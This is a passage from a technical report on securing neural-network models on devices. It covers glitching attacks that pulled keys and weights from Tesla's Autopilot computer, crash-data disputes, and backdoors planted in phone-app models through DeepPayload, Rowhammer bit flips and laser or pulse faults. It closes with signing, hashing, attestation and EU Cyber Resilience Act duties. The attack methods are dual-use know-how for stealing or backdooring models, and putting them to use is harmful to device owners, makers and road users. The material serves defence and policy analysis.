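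| Key | Purpose | Where the chip handles it | Can an attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Security processor's memory | Yes |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the weights | Safety processor's memory | Yes |
| Storage key | Encrypts the storage | Memory during set-up, then a hardware slot | Uncertain |
| Chip's AES and HMAC keys | Encrypt data and derive other keys | Hardware slots only | Apparently not |

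The chip's root key also seemed to be safe.

Another computer with the board key could presumably impersonate that car when contacting Tesla. The damage is limited because the key is unique to one board, and Tesla could block a key it knew was stolen.

Losing the weight key is more serious. Tesla kept the decrypted weights inside the neural processor, but a thief with the key can copy the encrypted weights and decrypt them on any computer. One scrapped board is enough to steal the model used in other cars with the same hardware and software, assuming they all run the same one.

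Kühnapfel and colleagues advise designers to use key slots whenever possible. Their results support this, but an attacker who controls the chip can still use a key in a slot, even without being able to copy it. The weight key in flash is encrypted under one of the chip's safe keys, so the attacker's software could use the encryption circuit to decrypt the weight key and then read it from memory.

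To prevent this, the circuit would have to decrypt the weight key directly into another slot and have no way of sending it to memory. The hardware would have to enforce this, because a firmware rule doesn't stop an attacker who has replaced the firmware.

### The earlier glitch of an Nvidia chip

Tesla could have known about this kind of attack. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) had reported glitching the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in earlier Autopilot computers and a Mercedes-Benz infotainment system. They tested a development module, not a part from a car.

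The chip's permanent boot code contains a hidden loader for Nvidia's own tests, which runs any code it receives without checking a signature. Before opening the loader, the boot code reads a set of fuses, which are one-time switches inside the chip, to check whether the chip is a factory sample. A voltage glitch during this check made a chip from a product on sale act as if it were a factory sample. The researchers first succeeded after about eight hours of automated searching for the right timing, and could then open the loader in under ten seconds, usually in under two.

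The researchers also got keys that the chip should have protected. During a normal start, the boot code loads these keys and then sets a bit that blocks anyone from reading them again. The forced route skipped the instruction that sets this bit, so the keys stayed readable, and the researchers used them to decrypt the next stage of Nvidia's boot software. Keys that no software can ever read don't have this weakness, because their protection doesn't depend on an instruction that an attacker can make the chip skip.

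Bittner and colleagues found evidence that the same boot memory also holds a separate key that Nvidia assigns to each customer. The customer uses its key to encrypt secrets before sending them to a factory it doesn't fully trust. The keys are class secrets, and nobody can change them in chips already made.

Nvidia reproduced the result and said that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For chips already on sale, it suggested covering the board with tough epoxy resin and fixed metal shields. This slows the attack, but an attacker who only needs to break one unit could move the chip to a custom board.

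### Building a chip that resists glitches

Bittner and colleagues recommend that new chips combine two defenses. Circuits can monitor the supply voltage and shut the chip down when the voltage drops suddenly, as modern smart cards do. Boot code can repeat important checks, so that a single error isn't enough to get past them.

The Hardware 4 figures allow a rough estimate of how much a repeated check would help. If the attacker needed two independent glitches in the same start-up, each with a 1 in 206 chance of success, about 1 attempt in 42,000 would work. At 33 attempts a second, that takes about 21 minutes on average instead of six seconds. The second check would also make the right timing much harder to find, but once the attacker has found it, 21 minutes is a short wait for someone who only needs to steal the weights once. Repeated checks would matter more against an implant that has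 to get past them every time the car starts.

Another car part shows that stronger protection is possible. *Happy Little Accidents*, the abstract of a June 2025 TROOPERS talk, describes an attack on a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the part that stops a car from starting without its key. The immobiliser had voltage and clock monitors, sealed fuse bits and active memory protection, and the attack only partly succeeded. But an immobiliser's microcontroller is much simpler than the Autopilot chip. Bittner and colleagues note that large chips are harder to protect because they have several power supplies and draw more current.

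### Theft from one board, tampering with one car

The attack is much better suited to stealing the model than to tampering with a stranger's car. A thief can buy a scrapped board, open it and take as long as necessary. To alter someone else's car, an attacker has to reach the computer, modify it and put it back without the owner noticing.

The glitch also does not permanently change the chip, which compares the root certificate with the same stored hash at the next start. The attacker would therefore have to leave behind an implant that repeats the glitch at every start. Bittner and colleagues think this is realistic for the Nvidia chip because hackers had already sold such an implant for the Nintendo Switch console. They warn that changed software could affect how a car reacts to people in its path.

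An owner has far easier access. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* relays reports that the team switched on a hidden setting called "Elon Mode". Notebookcheck said it gives users more control over the car's driving features. An owner who switches it on is tampering with their own car, but other people on the road share the risk.

### Who wants to get in

Tesla has a clear interest in keeping people out. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Full Self-Driving, the company's most advanced driver assistance, decides whether Tesla is worth a lot or almost nothing. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot* reports that Werling told Der Spiegel the team was very surprised at how easily it reached company secrets, and adds that competitors could use the information. A copy of the weights would also help anyone looking for adversarial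 examples. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this as a benefit, because independent researchers could find the model's weaknesses too.

The same computer also holds recordings of what happened before a crash. Tesla stores them in its own format, and *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) explains that investigators therefore depend on the company's help. Owners may depend on it too. The Star's *Your Tesla could explain why it crashed* (2020) describes how hard it is to get the data and tells of Michael Casuga, who sued after a crash in which he claimed Autopilot had suddenly pulled his car to the left.

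A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much can depend on these recordings. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked truck. The driver had looked away to pick up a phone. The car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, August 2025) reports that when the victims' side asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it didn't have it.

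The police still had the Autopilot computer. In 2024 the victims' lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, or Green, who later helped the Berlin team obtain hardware. He worked from a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the key data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

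The jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped Tesla, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay for recovering it.

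According to the published account, Green didn't have to break any encryption keys. The driver had owned the car for about three months, so its computer probably predated Hardware 3 and had unencrypted storage. InsideEVs reported that Green had also recovered a crash video from a Hardware 2.5 unit that a junkyard sent him. The encryption Tesla added later protects against thieves, but it would also have prevented the victims' expert from reading the storage.

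Crash data can also clear the maker. After a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a woman, investigators found that a person had been driving and had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*). In another fatal crash, Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the details were blacked out in the published version (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of finding if only the maker can read the full record.

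Owners also have reason to want strong encryption. On one board, the Berlin team recovered a video with location data that the previous owner had deleted. Anyone who buys a used or scrapped computer and gets past its protections could do the same.

### Tesla's response and the shrinking access

The researchers told Tesla about the Hardware 3 attack, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Tesla had not publicly responded when the electronics site Hackster published *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. Tesla had quickly fixed an earlier problem that the team found in the infotainment system, but it can't fix this one the same way because the vulnerable comparison is in read-only memory. Cars already on the road will stay vulnerable unless Tesla replaces the computer.

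Tesla rewards people who report flaws, and Green told Kushner that the company had offered him $15,000 for each software vulnerability. But he told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla was tightening access to crash data, and that he could no longer extract it if the Key Largo crash happened today. In July 2026, Infox.ru's *Специалист из России помог привлечь Tesla к ответственности за смертельное ДТП* reported his view that Tesla had restricted access further since the verdict. These claims come from one hacker, but Kühnapfel and colleagues also wrote that the opportunity for outside analysis was disappearing.

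Tesla could protect the weights better and still give investigators the recordings from a crashed car, because Hardware 4 already encrypts the weights under a different key from the one used for storage. The snapshot reveals some of the model's outputs, but a few seconds of outputs are of little use to someone trying to imitate the model.

Tesla has made some of this information easier to get. Harper Shaw Investigation Consultants (2026) found that dashcam files recorded since December 2025 contain the speed, steering angle, location and Autopilot state for every frame of video. An investigator can read this data from the video file without attacking the Autopilot computer. The data shows whether Autopilot was on, but a case like Key Largo also depends on what the system detected and when.

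## Altering a model in place: swapped files, flipped bits and hidden triggers

Crash recordings can show what a car's model detected, but not whether someone had altered the model beforehand. An attacker can alter a model in its stored file, in working memory, or as the processor reads a weight, so a check that detects a swapped file may miss a bit flipped in memory.

### DeepPayload: hidden triggers in phone apps

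A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's answer when a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Otherwise the model works normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by retraining the model or adding doctored examples to its training data. Neither method suits someone who has only a finished model built for phones, because its file format leaves out what training requires.

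*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) got around this by adding to the model without changing its weights. The tool takes the compiled model apart and inserts a small network that detects the trigger, along with a switch that outputs either the model's own answer or the attacker's.

Neural networks have no if-then instruction, so the switch uses multiplication. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a picture shows a dog, and the attacker wants it to output 0.99 whenever a red warning sign is in view. For a picture of a cat, the model's own output is 0.05. If the small network detects the sign, the switch calculates 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.99. Otherwise, the switch calculates 0 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, which matches the model's own output, so nobody notices a difference.

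Adding the backdoor to five well-known image models slowed them by less than 2 milliseconds per picture. It also lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because the small network sometimes detected a trigger that was not there.

To test the trigger, 30 volunteers took 12 photos each, most of them showing a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. The paper's 93.5 percent success rate for the icon includes photos without the icon that the network correctly ignored. The icon set off the backdoor in 89.3 percent of the photos that contained it, the mask in 73.2 percent and the letter in 58.1 percent. An attacker could improve these rates by choosing the angle and the lighting.

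Li, Hua and colleagues then searched 43,507 apps from Google Play for ones to alter, and found 116 with models in Google's formats. Their tool put a backdoor into 54 of these, and the apps still ran. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. Another, which reads traffic signs for drivers, mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-stopping sign. The researchers submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none were flagged. Most antivirus programs look for suspicious code, and the attack had not changed any code.

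The attack failed on the other 62 apps. Of these, 34 resisted repackaging, for instance by checking their own signatures and refusing to run after a change. The remaining 28 used unfamiliar file formats, inputs other than pictures, or number types the tool didn't support, and a better tool could handle most of those. Resistance to repackaging was therefore the only real defence the researchers found. It may not protect an app that downloads its model separately or keeps it in shared storage, because an attacker could replace the model without changing the app.

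The 54 successes show only that these apps would run an altered model. An attacker would still have to get one onto a stranger's phone, by persuading the owner to install the altered app or by replacing the model file some other way.

### One flipped bit in an 8-bit weight

An attacker can also change individual weights. Many devices store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127 and multiply it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.01, the number 35 represents a weight of 0.35. In binary, 35 is 00100011. From right to left, the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128.

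Suppose the input to this weight is 2, and the neuron's other inputs add 0.50 to its total.

| Change | Stored number | Weight | Neuron's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 34 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| Second-highest bit flipped | 99 | 0.99 | 2.48 |
| Highest bit flipped | −93 | −0.93 | −1.36 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes the total by about as much as ordinary rounding does. Flipping the highest bit makes the total negative. If a ReLU step follows, the neuron's output drops from 1.20 to zero, and the rest of the calculation loses whatever feature the neuron had detected.

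An 8-bit format limits the damage, since no single flip can change this weight by more than 1.28. Floating-point formats have no such limit, because some of their bits store an exponent that sets the number's size. In the 16-bit version common on graphics processors, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.35 multiplies it by 65,536, to about 22,900. A weight that large can outweigh the rest of its layer.

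### Rowhammer: flipping bits from another program

A phone's or computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory rewrites every row of bits many times a second. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can speed up the leak in one row by repeatedly reading the rows next to it. If enough charge drains from a bit before the next rewrite, the bit flips. A program can use this attack, called Rowhammer, to change memory it has no permission to access.

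In newer memory, fewer row accesses are needed to flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) notes that the number fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type common in phones.

In 2019 researchers developed a way to find the bits in a model that do the most damage when flipped, using the model's weights and some test data. Flipping about 28 of them reduced one small image network to guessing. A year later, the DeepHammer project carried out such an attack on a real computer. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) used Rowhammer to plant a hidden trigger in a classifier on actual hardware. Earlier work had only simulated this.

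In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in models with full-precision weights by flipping only one well-chosen bit. On average, the trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time, and the models lost 0.06 percent of their normal accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit method for models with smaller number formats.

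Flipping exactly that bit is difficult. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05 percent of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from one device to the next. An attacker therefore can't work out a set of flips on one phone and reuse it on another. The attack program has to find vulnerable cells in the victim's own memory, then get the operating system to put the right part of the model there.

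Lin and colleagues showed that bits in a graphics card's memory can be flipped too. They produced eight flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, and a single flip cut the accuracy of five image models by 56 to 80 percent. They assumed that the card's error correction was off and that the attacker's program shared the card with the victim's.

### CoarseHammer: a flip almost anywhere will do

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require flipping one exact bit. Models with 8-bit weights usually store a few numbers in a larger format. In image networks, these are mainly the biases, the constants added to each neuron's total. If a 32-bit bias has a scale of 0.0001, flipping its bit worth 2²⁰ (about a million) would shift the total by about 105, compared with 2.56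 for the highest bit of the weight above. A shift that large leaves the neuron stuck at its highest or lowest output, whatever the input.

In the image classifier ResNet18, flipping one random bit in these larger numbers typically cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights typically changed nothing.

Abumandour and colleagues' attack, CoarseHammer, can therefore use a flip at any bit of the larger numbers. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights or any test data. Encrypting the weights while leaving the architecture readable, as STMicroelectronics' encryption does, would not hide the information the attacker needs.

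The team ran the attack on an Intel server whose memory had the standard built-in protection against Rowhammer. Once they had mapped the weak cells, each attack took 24 to 32 seconds. The table gives results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Task | Average flips per attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (median) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 2.4 | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
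| ResNet8 | Small colour photos | 3.0 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Detecting a person | 5.3 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| ResNet50 | Small colour photos | 10.0 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | Small colour photos | 13.9 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice questions | 128.5 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Fewer flips would often have been enough. In simulations where every attempted flip worked, a successful attack took a median of 4 flips on ResNet18 and 24 on the most resistant language model.

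CoarseHammer is the strongest published result against 8-bit models, but it was demonstrated on a server. A phone has similar memory, and Rowhammer has worked on phones for other purposes, though the attacker would have to adapt the method to the phone's software. The attack can't alter weights that a microcontroller keeps in flash or on the processor chip. CoarseHammer also reduces the model to guessing, which the user would probably notice. The one-bit trigger is much harder to notice but also harder to plant.

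### Laser faults in a microcontroller

Attacking flash memory requires a different method. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) aimed a laser at an ARM Cortex-M3, the same type of microcontroller that CSI NN attacked through its emissions. They first milled away the chip's packaging to expose the silicon.

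The chip reads a bit in flash by comparing a small current with a reference level. A laser pulse adds current, so a 0 reads as a 1, while a bit that is already 1 stays the same. In the 8-bit example, the laser could turn the weight 35 into −93, but not the reverse.

The main test used a network that had 620 weights and biases and recognised handwritten digits with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers calculated which weights mattered most and fired the laser only when the chip read those. Forcing 5 bits to 1, about a thousandth of the model's bits, cut accuracy to 39 percent. Forcing 10 bits cut it to 25 percent, and more faults did not lower it further. The results closely matched simulations, so a test laboratory could use simulation to decide where to aim the laser.

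Dumont and colleagues were testing the worst case, so they worked with full knowledge of the weights and added a signal to the program to trigger the laser at the right moment. An attacker with a sealed product would have to do much more preparation.

The same fault can help a thief copy the model. If forcing a bit to 1 changes the model's output, the bit must have been 0. In a simulation with a network of 109,000 weights and biases, this test recovered the highest bit of 91.9 percent of them, which shows whether each is negative. Rakin expects thieves to use this kind of rough information when training an imitation.

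Cheaper tools can also disturb a model. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on a Cortex-M4, neither of which requires opening the chip. Their attacker first plants a backdoor in the model, for example through a supplier. The trigger is the pattern that a pulse creates inside the network during inference, so the camera picture can look ordinary. The backdoor evaded several established detection methods, which look for triggers in the input.

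### Signing the model and checking it at load

A device can recognise a swapped model if the maker signs a hash of the complete model, including its architecture, weights and version number. Before using the model, the device recalculates the hash and verifies the signature with the maker's public key. The parts DeepPayload adds would change the hash, so the device would refuse the model.

The attacker must not be able to change the code that checks the model. An app that checks its own model offers limited protection, because someone who can edit the model can often edit the check too. Secure boot helps if it covers the checking code and the software around the model, such as the code that prepares images.

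The device also has to check the same copy it runs. If it verifies the file in storage and then reads it again, an attacker who controls the storage can swap the file between the two reads. TZ-LLM avoids this by first moving each piece of the model into protected memory and comparing checksums there.

These checks are practical even on small chips. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found microcontrollers can support secure boot and write protection for their memory.

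A signature shows who approved a model but not how it behaves. If a supplier plants a backdoor before the maker signs, the altered model passes every later signature check. To guard against this, the maker would have to control who can change the model during development and test it before signing.

### Why a valid signature misses a later flip

A signature check at start-up covers only the bits in memory at that moment. If a Rowhammer attack later flips a bit in a camera's model, the file in storage is still correct and its signature still valid, but the processor now calculates with the altered copy in memory. The camera may run like this for months. If it restarts, it loads a clean copy and the evidence is lost.

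The device can detect a flipped bit by rehashing the model's copy in memory while the model is in use and comparing the result with a trusted reference hash. The reference must be in protected storage, or an attacker could change it along with the model. The interval between checks also matters, because a camera that processes 30 pictures a second and checks once a minute could process up to 1,800 with an altered model before detecting the change.

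Some designs save time by checking only the parts of a model that earlier attacks targeted. One protects the highest bits of the 8-bit weights, and another hashes the layers that a search for damaging bits would choose. According to Abumandour and colleagues, CoarseHammer gets past both because it attacks the biases. A run-time check therefore has to cover the entire model. Ranger, a defence that limits unusually large values inside the network, did not change CoarseHammer's success rate, because 8-bit models already limit their values in nearly the same way.

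Even a complete hash of the model misses two attacks:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in the running program code that does the model's calculations. The weights stay correct, so the check has to cover this code too.
- The laser changes a weight only as the chip reads it, and the value in flash stays the same. A hash calculated a moment later matches.

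The device could catch the laser fault by running each inference twice and comparing the answers, which roughly doubles the time. The attacker could try to repeat the fault in the second run, so the chip should also vary its timing. Dumont and colleagues knew of no defence designed for attacks on weights that anyone had tested against real faults.

Other defenses prevent or repair flips in memory. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), this memory corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three or more can defeat it, so it should repair most scattered flips. The operating system can instead keep different programs' data apart in memory so that no program can disturb another's. Abumandour and colleagues cite one such design that uses 7.2 percent more memory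 on average and another that can use up to 50 percent more.

### Refusing old versions

Suppose version 6 of a model misreads a certain road sign and version 7 fixes the mistake. A signature check would still accept version 6, because the maker's signature on it is still valid.

Secure boot enforces a minimum version number for firmware, and the same method works for models as long as the minimum can only go up. After version 7 has started correctly, the device raises the minimum to 7 and rejects version 6. If the maker updates the model separately from the firmware, the model needs its own minimum, because a check on the firmware's version would not detect an old model.

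This makes it harder for the maker to undo a bad update. If version 7 turns out to be worse, the maker has to sign the old weights again as version 8.

### Attestation for the firmware and the model

A device that checks its own model can refuse to run an altered one, but a bank or plant operator elsewhere can't tell whether the check took place. Attestation gives them a signed report from the device. Ordinary reports cover the chip and its firmware, so they may leave out a model stored in a separate file.

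*Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024) proposes a second report for the model. The method works as follows:

1. A remote service requests a report and supplies a random number, so that the device can't resend an old one.
2. The chip's secure software produces a report on the chip and its firmware, signed with a key from the chip maker.
3. The device produces a second report, signed with a different key, that gives the model's name, version, publisher and hash. It also contains a hash of the first report, so an attacker can't pair it with a report from another device.
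4. The service verifies both signatures and compares the contents with the values it expects.

The researchers built this on an STMicroelectronics microcontroller running a model that detects machine faults from sound. In the simplest version, both reports together take 27.8 milliseconds and 1,084 bytes, compared with an assumed 15 to 20 milliseconds for one inference. That overhead is small if the service requests them once an hour. A report that also describes the model's architecture can take up to six times as long as an inference, and the model's part alone can reach 9,468 bytes.

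Memory is a bigger constraint. The secure software takes up 360 kilobytes of the chip's 2 megabytes of flash. The device also reserves space for a second copy of its software to install updates safely, which halves the space for the model from about 1,282 to 641 kilobytes. As a result, the largest uncompressed model in the tests no longer fitted.

The 27.8-millisecond version uses a model hash that the maker stored in advance. It confirms which model the device should be running, but the report would stay the same if a bit in the model flipped later. To detect the flip, the device has to hash the model again for each report, which takes longer.

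The prototype also seems vulnerable to an attacker who controls the ordinary part of the chip, where the model runs. That part shares the model with the secure part in small pieces for hashing, so the attacker could share a clean copy while running an altered one. It would be safer for the secure part to read the model in use directly.

An attestation report can also be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. The Berlin team extracted the key that identifies a Tesla Autopilot computer to Tesla's servers. An attacker who extracted an attestation key the same way could sign a false report on any computer.

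### Which defence stops which attack

The table assumes that the attacker cannot change the checking code or steal its keys, and that attestation uses a fresh hash of the working model.

| Attack | Signature check at load | Minimum version | Repeated hash of the whole model | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or edited file | Stops it | No effect | Detects it | Reports it |
| Old version with a valid signature | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Reports the version |
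| Bit flipped in the loaded weights | No effect | No effect | Detects it at the next check | Reports it if asked afterwards |
| Bit flipped in the running code | No effect | No effect | Only if the hash covers the code | Only if the hash covers the code |
| Laser fault while reading a weight | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Backdoor added before signing | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

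For most products, the first two defences take priority, because swapping a file is much easier than flipping bits and works on many devices at once. Repeated hashing makes sense when a device runs other people's programs alongside a model that matters for safety. Laser faults matter mainly when an attacker can gain a lot from one device.

### Strangers and device holders

A stranger first has to gain access to the device. Rowhammer suits this attacker because an ordinary program can carry it out, so a malicious app might be enough. A laser attack would mean taking the device away, opening its chip and returning it without the owner noticing. The owner and the maker both want to prevent a stranger's tampering, so the owner will usually welcome a device that refuses altered software.

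The person who holds the device may have their own reasons to tamper with it. The 54 apps that Li, Hua and colleagues altered included an attendance checker, a parental control app for a child's phone and an app that confirms that a patient has taken their medicine. In each case, someone other than the user relies on the app's result. An employee who wants to appear present can install an altered app on their own phone and doesn't have to get it onto a stranger's.

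A check inside the app does little against this kind of attacker, who can remove it. Attestation works better because the employer's server can reject results from a device that doesn't report the right firmware and model. The server could also run the check itself on an uploaded picture, but that loses some of the privacy and speed of a local model.

There appears to be no public record of a criminal altering the model on a device outside a laboratory. Researchers backdoored their own copies of the apps, and the bit-flip and laser results come from test equipment. The hidden "Elon Mode" in Tesla's computer comes closest, but it is a software setting, and researchers reportedly switched it on.

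This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Attackers often have easier options, such as changing an alarm's threshold or fooling an intact model with a doctored picture. But tampering could also go unnoticed, since a backdoored model behaves normally nearly all the time and the antivirus programs on VirusTotal missed every altered app. After an accident, an investigator would need a hash of the model recorded before the device restarted, because a restart removes a flipped bit.

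## What the law requires as a minimum

A buyer can't see whether a camera checks its model for tampering before running it, and few would know to ask. This is partly why governments have started to set minimum security rules for connected devices.

A hypothetical company sells shops in the European Union a camera that recognises goods and alerts staff when a customer leaves without paying for something. The recognition model was expensive to train, and every camera holds a copy. If the model leaks, a competitor can sell a similar camera for less. If someone alters it, the camera may miss thefts or lead staff to accuse an honest customer.

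The main law for this kind of product is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847). It covers nearly all commercial hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It excludes cars, medical devices and certified aviation products because they have their own rules, so it doesn't apply to Tesla's Autopilot computer. It also excludes products made only for defence.

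### Which duties already apply

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages:

- Rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since 11 June 2026.
- Makers have had to report attacks and serious incidents since 11 September 2026.
- The security requirements for products, and nearly everything else, apply from 11 December 2027.

*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, a July 2026 notice from the European Commission, confirmed the September 2026 and December 2027 dates. So in December 2026 the Act doesn't yet require the camera maker to encrypt or sign anything.

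Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. For hardware, the date applies to each unit rather than to the design, so a camera built to a 2025 design will have to comply if the maker first supplies it in 2028. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) takes this reading from the EU's general guide to product rules.

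The reporting duty has no such exemption and covers older products too. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by a German security consultancy, explains that the reporting period starts once the maker is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product, so a published flaw in one of the camera's components isn't enough to start it.

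Makers will often not have to report model theft under this duty. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it "without permission of the system owner". A thief who buys a camera and reads out the model owns the system, so the theft would not count. But the maker would probably have to report the theft of its signing key from the company network, because the thief could then sign false updates for every customer's camera.

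### Matching security to risk

The Act first requires a product to have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". To work out what is appropriate, the maker must assess the risks before selling the product, considering its intended and foreseeable use, where it will operate, the assets that need protection and how long people will use it. The maker then states how the product meets each of 13 more specific requirements, or justifies why it considers a requirement inapplicable. All of this goes into the technical file, which the authorities can ask to see.

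The European Union defines risk as a combination of how much loss or disruption an incident would cause and how likely it is. This leaves makers a lot of discretion in judging risk. A camera on a shop ceiling is harder to reach than a sensor in a field, but staff, cleaners and repairers can all get to it, and anyone can buy one. An honest assessment would cover both the installed camera and one that a thief can examine on a workbench.

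The Commission's guidance limits how far a maker can use this room to save money. According to Schutzwerk, a maker can't show that it has dealt with a risk adequately by citing only cost, commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk. It also can't pass an unsolved design problem to the customer. For example, a note in the manual to use the camera only on trusted networks doesn't replace a login on its control interface. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* adds that the guidance treats a router differently from a smart speaker or from equipment that controls critical infrastructure.

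The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The security requirements don't apply until late 2027, so the court has had no case about them to decide.

### Confidentiality, integrity and updates

Three of the 13 requirements matter most for a model on a device.

The confidentiality requirement covers data, "personal or other", that the product stores, sends or processes. The Act gives state-of-the-art encryption as an example of how to protect it. A model's weights are data, so on a literal reading the requirement covers them.

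The product has to protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user" and report any corruption. This covers a model whether it is classed as a program or as data. The model is still part of the product if the camera downloads it after the sale. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a fitness band and its phone app, which form one product because the band needs the app to work.

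The maker has to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates, which consumer products should normally install automatically unless the user opts out. Security updates have to be free and continue for as long as the product is expected to be used, so a camera that shops will use for eight years needs eight years of support. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Where technically feasible, security fixes have to come separately from new functions, so a shop shouldn't have to accept a retrained model to get a fix for the network software.

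A new model can also trigger a fresh assessment. An update that fixes a weakness in how the camera recognises goods would not normally require one. But if an update enabled the same camera to recognise faces, it would change the purpose for which the maker had assessed the product. That is a substantial modification, so the maker would have to assess the camera again.

The Act specifies very few mechanisms. It doesn't mention secure boot, trusted execution environments or resistance to glitching and side-channel attacks. A maker could use any of these to meet the requirements, or argue that its product doesn't need them.

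The requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities could also affect the choice of chip. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it "under practical operational conditions". If the permanent start-up code in the camera's processor is open to a published glitching attack, as Tesla's was, no update can repair it. The maker could argue that nobody will glitch a camera on a shop ceiling. That argument is reasonable if the worry is tampering, but weaker if an attacker can open one camera and extract a class secret that works on all the others.

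### Product classes and who checks them

Most products belong to an ordinary class in which makers may assess themselves. The Act puts riskier types into higher classes.

| Class | Examples | How the maker shows conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most connected products | Its own assessment is enough |
| Important, class I | Home security cameras, smart door locks, biometric readers, operating systems, microcontrollers with security functions | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards, or else an outside body |
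| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers | An outside body, or a European certificate at the level "substantial" or higher |
| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, smart meter gateways | A European certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory, otherwise as for class II |

The outside body either examines the design documents and samples of the product's critical parts or audits the maker's whole quality system. European certificates come from schemes under a separate EU law. Private certificates such as PSA Certified and SESIP can support a maker's technical file.

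A higher class changes who checks the product, but not the list of security requirements. A home camera in class I and a shop camera in the ordinary class both need security appropriate to their risks.

The shop camera probably belongs in the ordinary class, because class I lists security cameras only under smart home products and this one is for businesses. A version that unlocked the staff entrance by recognising faces would probably count as a biometric reader and move up to class I. The processor inside may belong to class I or II when its manufacturer sells it separately, but the camera's own class depends on the core function of the finished product.

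The maker can write its own assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark without having an outsider try to break into the camera. National authorities can check later, including by buying products under a cover identity. Fines for failing to meet the security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The European radio rules and EN 303 645

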